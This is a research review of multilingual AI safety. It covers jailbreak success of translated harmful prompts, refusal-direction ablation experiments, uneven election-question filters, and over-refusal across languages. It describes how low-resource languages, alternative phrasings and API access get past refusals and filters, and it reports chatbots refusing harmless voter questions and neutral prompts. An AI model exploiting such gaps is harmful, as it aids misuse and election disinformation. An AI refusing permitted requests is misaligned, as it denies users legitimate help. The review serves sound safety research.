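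*IndicSafe* (2026) concludes that tokenizers' coverage of scripts did not cause the safety differences it found among 12 South Asian languages, because two multilingual tokenizers could represent every word in its prompts. This is weak evidence, since a tokenizer can represent a word and still break it into many pieces. The two tokenizers also came from language models other than the chatbots it tested.

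### Separating the causes with item response theory

A failure rate alone can't show whether a model gave an unsafe answer because the model is weak, the request is cleverly worded or the language is difficult. Exam designers have a similar problem. If two pupils each score 60% on different exams, the one who sat the harder exam may be more able. Item response theory estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It rates a question as hard if even strong pupils get it wrong, and a pupil as strong if they get many hard questions right.

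Koyejo, working with Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and Sang Truong, applied this method to multilingual safety. The pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a right answer. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample.

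The study's equation for the probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the model's ability, θ + δ, equals the difficulty of the request, β + γ + τ, and higher when ability exceeds difficulty.

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The model's general robustness |
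| δ (delta) | How much stronger or weaker this model is in this language than in English |
| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language is for models in general |
| τ (tau) | The extra gap for this prompt in this language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero in English. The following example uses invented numbers. A model with θ = 2 receives the same prompt, with β = 0 and α = 1, in English and Swahili.

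| Invented figures | Ability (θ + δ) | Difficulty (β + γ + τ) | Ability minus difficulty | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Swahili, with τ = 0 | 2 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.2 + 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Swahili, with τ = 2 | 2 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.2 + 2 | −0.5 | 38% |

The effects Swahili has on prompts in general raise the chance of an unsafe answer to this one from 12% to 18%. If something specific to this prompt also goes wrong in Swahili, the chance rises to 62%.

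To tell γ from τ, the researchers needed some prompts that behave alike in every language. They chose the 40 whose difficulty varied least and assumed that τ was close to zero for those and small for most others. Under these assumptions, if poor translation made every Swahili prompt harder, for example, the equation would count the whole effect under γ.

The language of a request poorly predicted whether the answer would be safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the language alone scored 0.53, while the full equation, which also included the model and the request, scored 0.94. When the researchers withheld all the data for one language, the equation still scored 0.875 on average, using estimates for the models and requests from the other languages. So in these ten languages, the model and the request mattered far more than the language. The result might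 be different for languages with much less text.

The Stanford team also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others, as if a single trait were responsible. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found three traits, including refusal strictness and truthfulness, across 192 models. The two results are compatible because the Stanford team tested only harmful requests, while the larger study combined eight safety benchmarks.

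### Mistranslation and local wording

Large values of τ show which prompts go wrong in which languages. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17–27%.

Koyejo's team reports that high-τ prompts are concentrated in physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences, while abstract harms such as discrimination have lower values. The theft result depends heavily on one prompt about stealing a car, which accounts for seven of the study's fifteen largest values, including the largest (8.56, in Swahili). Among the 100 largest values, theft has a mean of 4.02, but without those seven it would be about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. The mean for weapons, 2.70, doesn't depend on this prompt.

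Mistranslation can change a prompt's meaning. The Bengali version of the same prompt is about warming a car, because the translator misread the slang term for starting one without a key. In another prompt, the Bengali translation changed illegal drugs to medicine.

But bad translation explains little of the overall pattern. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in about 11%. Although the worst translations had an average τ of 0.58, against 0.13 for the good ones, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole set.

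Translation could still play a larger role in other studies. People translated MultiJail's prompts, whereas Migone used commercial translation software for 78 languages. The 1% also covers only differences between prompts, since γ would absorb any problem common to a whole language. The study's finding about tokens has the same limit. Prompts that needed more tokens relative to English did not have higher values of τ, but if a language's script causes every word to be broken up, the whole language would be harder, as Shah and colleagues suggest, and γ would absorb that effect.

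Some harms are also hard to translate from one culture to another. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One prompt asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. A model may be less likely to treat such a request as dangerous in Bengali. Translated test sets also miss harms that exist only locally, such as the "banana" slur.

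### The configurations that were weaker in English

Twenty-two configurations had their highest failure rate in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. The reversal is less widespread than this count suggests, because DeepSeek's four configurations are a single model at different settings. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were weakest in English.

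The effect was large only for Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was about 3%, so its differences between languages were small. Grok's many configurations in the study also helped make English the least safe language overall.

Confusion does not fully explain why Grok did better in other languages than in English. The researchers found that it had failed to understand the language in 2.2% of responses. After they removed these, its English results were still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than its results in low-resource languages. In a manual check of 300 cases, the English response typically gave detailed help while the low-resource version was a short refusal.

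Koyejo's team can't explain the reversal. People wrote the prompts in English, so the prompts may work best in English, but that would affect every company's models, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese on the same prompts. A second test set also produced 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53, although they included eight from OpenAI and fewer from Grok. The companies may have trained their models for different things.

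Some newer models show no safety gap between English and other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores safety from 0 to 1 on English prompts and on a full set covering four languages, including English. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on the English prompts and 0.53 on the full set. Since a quarter of the full set is in English, Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

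### Measuring the refusal signal inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether a harmful request produces the same internal response in another language as it does in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built a dataset called LoDNA by translating a set of harmful English questions with Google Translate and having native speakers correct the translations. The speakers then wrote a second version of each question that expressed the same harm in local terms.

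At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The researchers averaged the states for harmful English prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is an arrow pointing from harmless to harmful, which they treat as the English refusal direction:

r(English) = average state for harmful English prompts − average state for harmless English prompts

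They calculated a matching arrow for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

retained signal = [r(English) · r(Twi)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose the English arrow is (10, 0) and the Twi arrow is (0.6, 5). The retained signal is (10 × 0.6 + 0 × 5)/(10 × 10 + 0 × 0), or 6%. Harmful Twi prompts move the model's state about half as far as English ones and in a mostly different direction.

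The real results are similar. The table shows the retained signal for the literal translations at layer 16 of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Retained signal (%) | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Six of the twelve values are negative, meaning harmful prompts moved the state slightly away from the English refusal direction. Five more are under 10%, and only Swahili in Llama is higher. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

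The study also reports a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the models' internal states for literal translations and for locally worded versions in the same language. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle. The figure doesn't compare African-language prompts with English ones, so it doesn't show that the models understood both almost equally well. Local wording made little difference to the models' internal state, and it can't be the main reason for the lost signal, because the literal translations had already lost nearly all of it. A model with strong guardrails in Hausa would have more protection for local wording to undermine.

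Oppong and colleagues go further and argue that the models understand the harmful meaning but fail to connect it to refusal. The high similarity doesn't establish this, since a model that understood neither version might also represent them alike. Individual answers are better evidence. Mistral complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood that request. But the native speakers also found repetition, invented content and corrupted script in many other answers, especially in Twi and Amharic.

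The internal signal is also only loosely linked to behaviour. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was about 1%, and it was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, even though Hausa had kept almost none of the English signal. This measure misses refusals in unexpected words or languages, so it probably understates how often the models refused. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the results may have been distorted because Amharic words were split into many pieces.

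### Is there one refusal direction for all languages?

Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They calculated a refusal direction from English prompts in much the same way, then removed it from the models' internal states while the models answered requests in other languages. Refusals largely disappeared in every language where the models had previously been safe. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect. When the researchers strengthened the English direction instead, Gemma-2-9B stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages.

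This experiment changed the model's behaviour, so it is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of directions. Wang and colleagues showed that when a model refuses in German or Thai, the refusal depends on a direction that English shares. Oppong and colleagues instead measured whether harmful prompts in Twi or Hausa activate that direction in the first place. A model can have one refusal mechanism for all languages, yet harmful prompts in some of them may not activate it.

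In their work on the shared direction, Wang and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in languages other than English. The harmful prompts that the models complied with lay between the two groups. They consider this a key reason why translated requests succeed. However, their separation score is an unreliable predictor of compliance. In Llama, it was higher for Yoruba than for German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

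The two studies also tested different languages, and none of the four African languages in LoDNA was among the 14 that Wang and colleagues tested. Yoruba, the closest match among those 14, was the exception in their results. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma cut compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, whereas compliance in most other languages fell to zero. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies used small Llama and Qwen2.5 models.

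Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests, both normally and after Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction.

| Compliance with harmful requests (%) | Normally | With the English direction strengthened |
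|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 |

The English direction clearly has some effect in all three languages, but harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik don't activate it enough on their own. Even with help activating it, the model complied with more than 40% of those requests.

Refusal directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik worked much less well in other languages. However, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so it must overlap with whatever produces refusals there. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction had a reliable effect on any language tested is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Bashkir direction had a weaker effect. Refusal directions are also difficult to extract from a language in which the model almost never refuses, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may then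 reflect little more than their topics.

Ivanova also found that the signal can be at a different depth in other languages. At layer 30, which gave the best English direction, the Bashkir direction was at almost a right angle to the English one. The two were most alike at around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik matched English most closely at around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at a single layer could therefore miss part of the signal. This may affect the figures of under 10% for the African languages, which come from layer 16, although Oppong and colleagues also examined other layers and found generally weak alignment there.

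Studies still disagree about whether the directions are parallel in every language. Wang and colleagues found them roughly parallel even for Yoruba, but Ivanova found that Yoruba's direction diverged substantially from English's in a larger Qwen model. The answer may vary between models, as it did for Swahili in LoDNA. A direct test would be to strengthen the English direction while a model responds to harmful requests in Twi or Amharic. If the results match those for Tajik, the model would refuse far more often but still comply with many of the requests.

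## Do election safeguards work equally well in every country and language?

In 2024, Google and Microsoft began blocking their chatbots' answers to many questions about elections. This kind of safeguard uses a filter to detect election questions and replace the chatbot's answer with a stock message, usually with a link to a search engine. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, displayed "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and pointed to Bing. Because the filter is separate from the model, it doesn't depend on refusal training carrying over from English to other languages. A company can choose to extend it to another language or another country's election. So when this safeguard is uneven, the company's decisions are a more likely cause than the model's grasp of the language.

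### When does refusing to answer protect voters?

The blocks followed tests in which chatbots did badly. In October 2023, two research groups, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, found factual errors in about a third of Copilot's answers about elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. In spring 2024, AI Forensics and the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur asked three chatbots for campaign strategies for the European Parliament elections, including one to discourage people from voting. Copilot suggested spreading deliberately false information about the EU. After Nieuwsuur contacted the companies, Google's Gemini refused all ten test requests in English and Dutch, and Microsoft soon added a similar block.

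Refusing to plan a disinformation campaign is clearly a protection, but it is less clear whether refusing to explain how to register to vote is one. For Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024), researchers asked four chatbots five practical questions about the European elections in ten languages. The table shows how each chatbot responded to its 50 questions.

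| Chatbot | Refused | Acceptable answer | Wrong or partly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 35 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 38 | 12 |

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit based in Berlin, considers Gemini's approach the responsible one. Voters can look elsewhere if they get no answer, but they may act on a wrong one. Both GPT models described how to vote by post in Portugal, which had no postal voting for this election. When asked in German how to appeal against the result, Copilot named an authority and a deadline from an article about electing staff representatives in companies.

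But a block like Gemini's would also have removed GPT-4o's 38 acceptable answers. Whether blocking would help voters overall depends on how many would then have found the right information themselves, which the study didn't test. Copilot gave the fewest wrong answers of the three chatbots that answered any questions, but only because it refused so often. Of the answers it gave, 37% were at least partly wrong, compared with 24% for GPT-4o.

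Blocking a harmless question, such as how to register to vote, guards against errors but is also over-refusal, so a high block rate isn't clearly good or bad. A difference in block rates between languages is easier to criticise, because the company has already decided that its chatbot shouldn't answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that since Microsoft chose blocking as its remedy, it should block in every language in which Copilot is available.

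### The 2024 audit of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT

The most detailed test of these blocks is AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024). Romano, Stanusch and colleagues wrote 100 questions that ordinary citizens might ask, such as whether voting is compulsory or who is most likely to win. Half were about that year's European elections and half about the US presidential election. The team used Google Translate to translate the questions from English into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. An automated system put every question to Copilot twice over two days in July 2024, using internet addresses in the Netherlands.

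Copilot blocked about half the questions on each election, but the rate varied enormously by language.

| Language | EU election questions blocked (%) | US election questions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 96 |
| Polish | 80 | 68 |
| Italian | 74 | about 50 |
| French | 72 | 74 |
| Spanish | 58 | about 50 |
| German | 28 | about 20 |
| Greek | 23 | about 20 |
| Romanian | 20–30 | 64 |
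| Swedish | 20–30 | about 50 |

Copilot blocked 28% of the EU questions asked in Dutch, even though an investigation with a Dutch news programme had prompted the safeguard.

In some languages, Copilot's block rate also depended on which election the question was about. On 20 pairs of questions that differed only in the election, Copilot blocked everything in English. In Italian it blocked 95% of the EU questions and half of the US ones, while in Spanish its block rate was 39 percentage points higher for the US election. Overall, these differences nearly cancelled out, with 55% of EU questions and 53% of US questions blocked. The audit therefore doesn't show that Copilot guarded the US election better in general.

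A smaller experiment suggests why the results were so erratic. The team took ten questions for each election and changed only the election's name, in five languages. Copilot blocked 98% of the questions that mentioned "US presidential" elections but 84% of those that mentioned "US" elections. For the European vote, it blocked 81% with "European parliamentary" and 62% with "Euro". The filter seems to have responded to particular phrases as well as to the topic, so a translated question could get past it just by using a less common name. Averaged over all the names, Copilot blocked 91% of the US questions and 72% of the European ones, but six of the ten questions were different for each election, which may explain some of the gap.

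Gemini was much more consistent. The team typed 100 of the questions into its website, 20 each in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, and Gemini blocked 98. The other two were requests in German for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with a list of mostly irrelevant videos. Copilot blocked about 50% of the same questions. ChatGPT had no visible election filter and answered most of the questions, sometimes wrongly. One wrong answer was that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

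However, Gemini's protection depended on how people accessed it. Software developers can connect their own programs to a model through an application programming interface (API). Romano and colleagues used APIs to send the ten campaign requests from the Nieuwsuur investigation to three Gemini and eight OpenAI models, and no election filter stopped any of them. Five of the eleven models offered ways to discourage people from voting. All the requests were in English, the language with the strongest protection on Copilot. Someone using another company's chatbot built on Gemini would have had less protection in English than a user of Google's own website had in Romanian.

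### Why was the block so weak in German?

Copilot blocked only 28% of the European questions asked in German. A shortage of text can't explain this, because German is one of the best-resourced languages. Copilot blocked nearly three times that share in Polish, which has less text online. Stanusch and colleagues consider missing data, technical omissions and Microsoft's decisions as possible causes of the differences between languages. Gemini's results show that Google had a filter working in German by the same month, so missing data is very unlikely to be the cause for German.

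For AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, researchers collected almost 600,000 answers to 817 questions about the September 2024 elections in three German states. In August, Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions. After AlgorithmWatch reported this to Microsoft, the rate rose to about 80%. That it more than doubled within weeks indicates that the gap came from how Microsoft had deployed the safeguard rather than from a shortage of German text.

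The improvement didn't extend to every kind of question. Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about the voting process, but for some questions about parties or candidates the rate was as low as 2%. This matters for people who are not well known, because chatbots tended to make up details when they lacked information. Some of the models AlgorithmWatch tested combined details about several people who shared a candidate's name, and some answers included false scandals.

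AlgorithmWatch also confirmed the weakness in Gemini's API. Gemini's website blocked election questions the most effectively, but Gemini was the least accurate model through the API, which lacked that block. There, 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first two state elections and 60% before the third. The figure for GPT-4o was about 14%.

Safeguards can also weaken quickly. Three months after the original audit, Stanusch and colleagues put the 50 EU questions to Copilot again in four languages. The block rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was roughly 30% in Dutch and Romanian. The gap between languages had almost disappeared, but only because English speakers had lost most of their protection. Microsoft gave no public explanation, but it may have decided that questions about the European elections no longer needed a block after the vote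 in June.

By January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election, Copilot's block on voting questions was complete in German. For *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, another study for Democracy Reporting International, Weinmann and Allen (2025) asked six chatbots 15 questions about the electoral process in both German and English. Gemini and Copilot refused all of them in both languages. The other four chatbots answered, but were less accurate in German. Weinmann and Allen report that 16% of responses were false or misleading in German and 7% in English. These figures appear to count refusals as responses, and the rates among the four chatbots that answered work out to about 23% and 10%.

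Copilot still answered political questions in that study, such as which party to vote for if you are worried about the economy. Weinmann and Allen judged nine of its 14 answers to be biased, mostly because they omitted left-wing parties. Gemini refused these questions as well.

### What do tests in the United States show?

The United States is a useful baseline because it is the home market of most of the companies concerned, and researchers tested chatbots there extensively before the November 2026 midterm elections. By then the main concern had shifted from whether chatbots decline to discuss elections to whether they give voters good answers and reject false claims, which is what most of these studies tested.

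The text results on false claims are good. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested six chatbots with common falsehoods about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the claims, even when the researchers pressed them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The details were less reliable, with a factual error in about a third of the responses and either an inaccuracy or a bad citation in half, according to an interview with Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

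The image results were much worse. Every generator the Brennan Center tried produced convincing fakes supporting the same falsehoods that the chatbots had rejected in text, including a scene of ballot-stuffing and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise such fakes as AI-generated, even ones they had made themselves. When the researchers repeated the image test in October, only one company had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). ChatGPT now drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

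Even for American elections in English, protection depends heavily on the type of output. A company's rule against endorsing a false claim in text doesn't necessarily stop its image generator from illustrating that claim.

The text results may also overstate how well the chatbots perform, because the falsehoods were old and journalists had debunked them many times. On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A single case can't give a failure rate, but it fits the worry that chatbots do worse without fact-checks to draw on. Many countries have far fewer fact-checkers than the United States, so chatbots could do worse on even those countries' oldest election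 falsehoods.

The best source comparing languages within one country is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In June 2026, the researchers tested six models in English and Spanish on questions about ten US states. For each state, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

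| Share of answers (%) | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' questions: accurate and complete | 71 | 55 |
| Voters' questions: outdated or inaccurate | 12 | 18 |
| False claims: refuted | 91 | 89 |
| False claims: user directed to reliable sources | 81 | 69 |

The models refuted false claims about equally well in English and Spanish, but Spanish speakers got worse help with voting. Most of the extra failures were omissions. An answer might state the basic rule correctly but leave out a deadline, or not mention that someone without identification could cast a provisional ballot. On whether a voter could vote by mail, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark.

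Plenty of text is available in Spanish, as in German. De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the models had the knowledge but left things out, so the gap won't necessarily close as models improve. They recommend that developers check whether answers in other languages meet the same standard of completeness as answers in English.

These figures are an imperfect baseline. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or controversies, which are harder than average, and asked each question only once. They also tested five of the six models through an API. The 2024 audits showed how much an API can differ from the version voters use, so a chatbot's own website might have blocked some of these questions or answered them better.

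### What do companies promise?

Companies' promises about elections are uneven, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Google told Democracy Reporting International in 2024 that it would restrict Gemini's answers, and did so. OpenAI added a disclaimer to ChatGPT's answers about elections, but it appeared only sometimes in the May 2024 test. Romano and colleagues found that none of the three companies they studied had published documentation of how its election safeguards worked, so outsiders couldn't tell which languages or elections the safeguards were supposed to cover.

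Some efforts are specific to one country. OpenAI and Anthropic have partnered with Democracy Works, an American non-profit, to improve the election information their chatbots give. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their data too early to capture the full effect of this work. They also object that such partnerships focus on major national elections and do too little for primaries, local elections and off-year elections. Voters in countries where a company has no such partner would presumably benefit even less.

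At least one company seems to have had no rule against election disinformation. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots to draft a hundred requests for deceptive election images, most refused. Grok complied, and its reply included a remark that its list of disallowed activities didn't mention election disinformation. In a later test, Grok's reply left out that remark, but it still wrote the requests.

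### Elections outside Europe and North America

Brazil is the best-documented case, and the law there requires the safeguard. In March 2026, the country's Superior Electoral Court approved rules on AI for the October general election, according to Richter (2026), *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. The rules forbid AI providers from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, even if the user asks.

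The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested seven chatbots in March, before the court published the rules, and again in May. Its researchers used new free accounts to ask questions in Portuguese, such as who the best candidate for president was. The second *Boca de IA* report (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Answers that ranked candidates (%) | March 2026 | May 2026 |
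|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 |
| Average | 66 | 78 |

The average rose after the ban, but only because of Meta AI. Without it, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI systematically blocked election questions in March, but Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, and the block was gone by May. ITS Rio thinks the new model may be the reason. If so, a routine update removed a safeguard that a court had made compulsory a month earlier.

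The changes for the other chatbots are less certain. Each chatbot's May score is based on 11 questions, so a single answer moves it by nine points, and ChatGPT's rise amounts to one answer. ITS Rio also reads the ban strictly, counting any ranking as a violation, even one that follows the order of the opinion polls. It acknowledges that there was no settled case law on what the rule covers. In one of its examples, Claude declined to say which candidate was best and then described the leading ones with their poll results, which a Brazilian judge might not consider a recommendation.

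Other tests found clearer violations. Some weeks after the rules appeared, the news agency AFP asked chatbots for the best candidates and reported the results in *Chatbots at the ballot box*, carried by Citizen Digital. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked politicians, and ChatGPT named two as "technically" the best options. In August, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates and spread false or misleading information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). The OECD's incident record is short and doesn't include how often this happened.

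The evidence doesn't establish that Brazilian voters get weaker safeguards than Americans or Europeans. Gemini refused every question about the European elections in May 2024 and ranked candidates in nearly every answer in Brazil two years later. Language can't explain the difference, because Portuguese was one of the ten languages in which it had refused, but Google may have relaxed the block everywhere in the meantime. The American studies from 2026 aren't directly comparable with the Brazilian ones, because they measured accuracy and responses to false claims, while the Brazilian studies counted rankings. To show a gap between countries, researchers would need to ask the same chatbots equivalent questions about both elections in the same week, as in the 2024 audit.

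Brazil is also too large a market for companies to overlook easily. It is among the top three countries for weekly use of ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (2026). But its institutions have weaker ties to AI companies than to older platforms. The electoral court has had agreements with social media companies since 2018, but Courthouse News reported that it had none with OpenAI and was unlikely to have one in time for the election. A review by 66 Brazilian organisations, described in Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says*, found significant gaps in how the main platforms protect elections. It covered the policies of social media and messaging apps and five AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

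There is less evidence from other countries. Weinmann and Allen summarise a test that Democracy Reporting International ran during Tunisia's 2024 presidential election. The four chatbots tested gave accurate information about the voting process only to a limited extent. The organisation had found the same in Europe, so the test does not show that Tunisians were worse off than Europeans.

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, but of answer quality rather than safeguards. Experts scored eight chatbots on sensitive topics in 15 countries. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, the averages were highest for Brazil and Egypt, both 4.38, and between 3.75 and 3.81 for Mexico, Romania and Colombia, which doesn't fit a simple divide between Western countries and the rest. Small differences in the averages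 mean little, because different experts scored different countries. Dragomir and colleagues think the scores partly follow how much good material about a country exists in English. Elections were among the topics for Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The chatbots described both countries' formal institutions well but were vaguer about how those in power keep control, for example by disqualifying rival candidates.

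None of these studies tested an election safeguard in India, Bangladesh, the Philippines or any country in sub-Saharan Africa, so they can't support a general claim that safeguards fail more often in non-Western elections. But Copilot once gave German voters weak protection, which is a good reason not to assume that a block works in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili until someone has tested it.

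## Where do guardrails refuse too much rather than too little?

When developers block election questions, including how to register to vote, they withhold legitimate help on purpose. Most over-refusal is accidental, but it also varies by language and subject, and perhaps by location. The people whom guardrails protect least aren't always the ones needlessly refused most often.

### Harmless requests in different languages

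In one clear case, English speakers were worse off than Swahili speakers. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts about groups of people and no Swahili ones, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Prompts about race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused nothing in either language. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English phrases. If so, Swahili speakers avoided these refusals because the safety training didn't carry over to their language, which is also why harmful requests in Swahili often succeed.

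*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to remove the hatred from a hateful message. Models wrongly refused these requests much more often in Spanish, while refusal rates in Chinese were consistently low. Both languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

In *TukaBench*, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages tested. But they gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages, a problem that a count of refusals does not measure.

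The direction of the gap also depends on the model. *PowerBench* tested 24 models in eight languages on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, along with other requests that models tend to refuse. Each model refused much more in some languages than in others, but those languages varied by model, so the differences largely cancelled out on average. A smaller test, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), detected no effect from translating parts of 50 harmless prompts into Spanish or Chinese, but with so few prompts it could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points.

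### Language and location in 700,000 responses

The largest study of uneven refusals is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 sensitive prompts about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally unsafe subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They then gave samples of these prompts to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 responses. They ran some models on their own computers and reached the others through virtual private networks, which made the requests appear to come from 12 countries.

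The study counts a complete refusal as hard moderation. It counts a reply as soft moderation if the reply evades the question, buries the answer in warnings, leaves out sensitive details, gives false information or changes the subject.

Neither kind of moderation is necessarily over-refusal. Many of the prompts were hateful or dangerous, and the researchers counted it as soft moderation when a model disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society, which most people would call a good answer. Moderation rates were 70% for generally unsafe prompts and 53% for hate speech, but only 17% for politics and 13% for religion, where legitimate questions are more common. The rates also depend heavily on which model judges the responses. The researchers' own classifier labelled 54% of responses as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT labelled 16% and 17%.

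The table shows combined results for three languages, averaged over all locations. The hard rate for Zulu and both separate rates for Portuguese are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Moderated responses (%) | Hard | Soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| German | 13.3 | 14.3 | 27.6 |
| Portuguese | 6.6 | 15.8 | 22.4 |

Of the 13 languages, German had the highest rate of outright refusal and Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models respond cautiously because they were trained on so little Zulu, or that they split harmless Zulu words into pieces resembling forbidden ones. A simpler possibility is that the models often misinterpreted the Zulu, which would produce many irrelevant replies, requests for clarification and false statements, all of which count as soft moderation.

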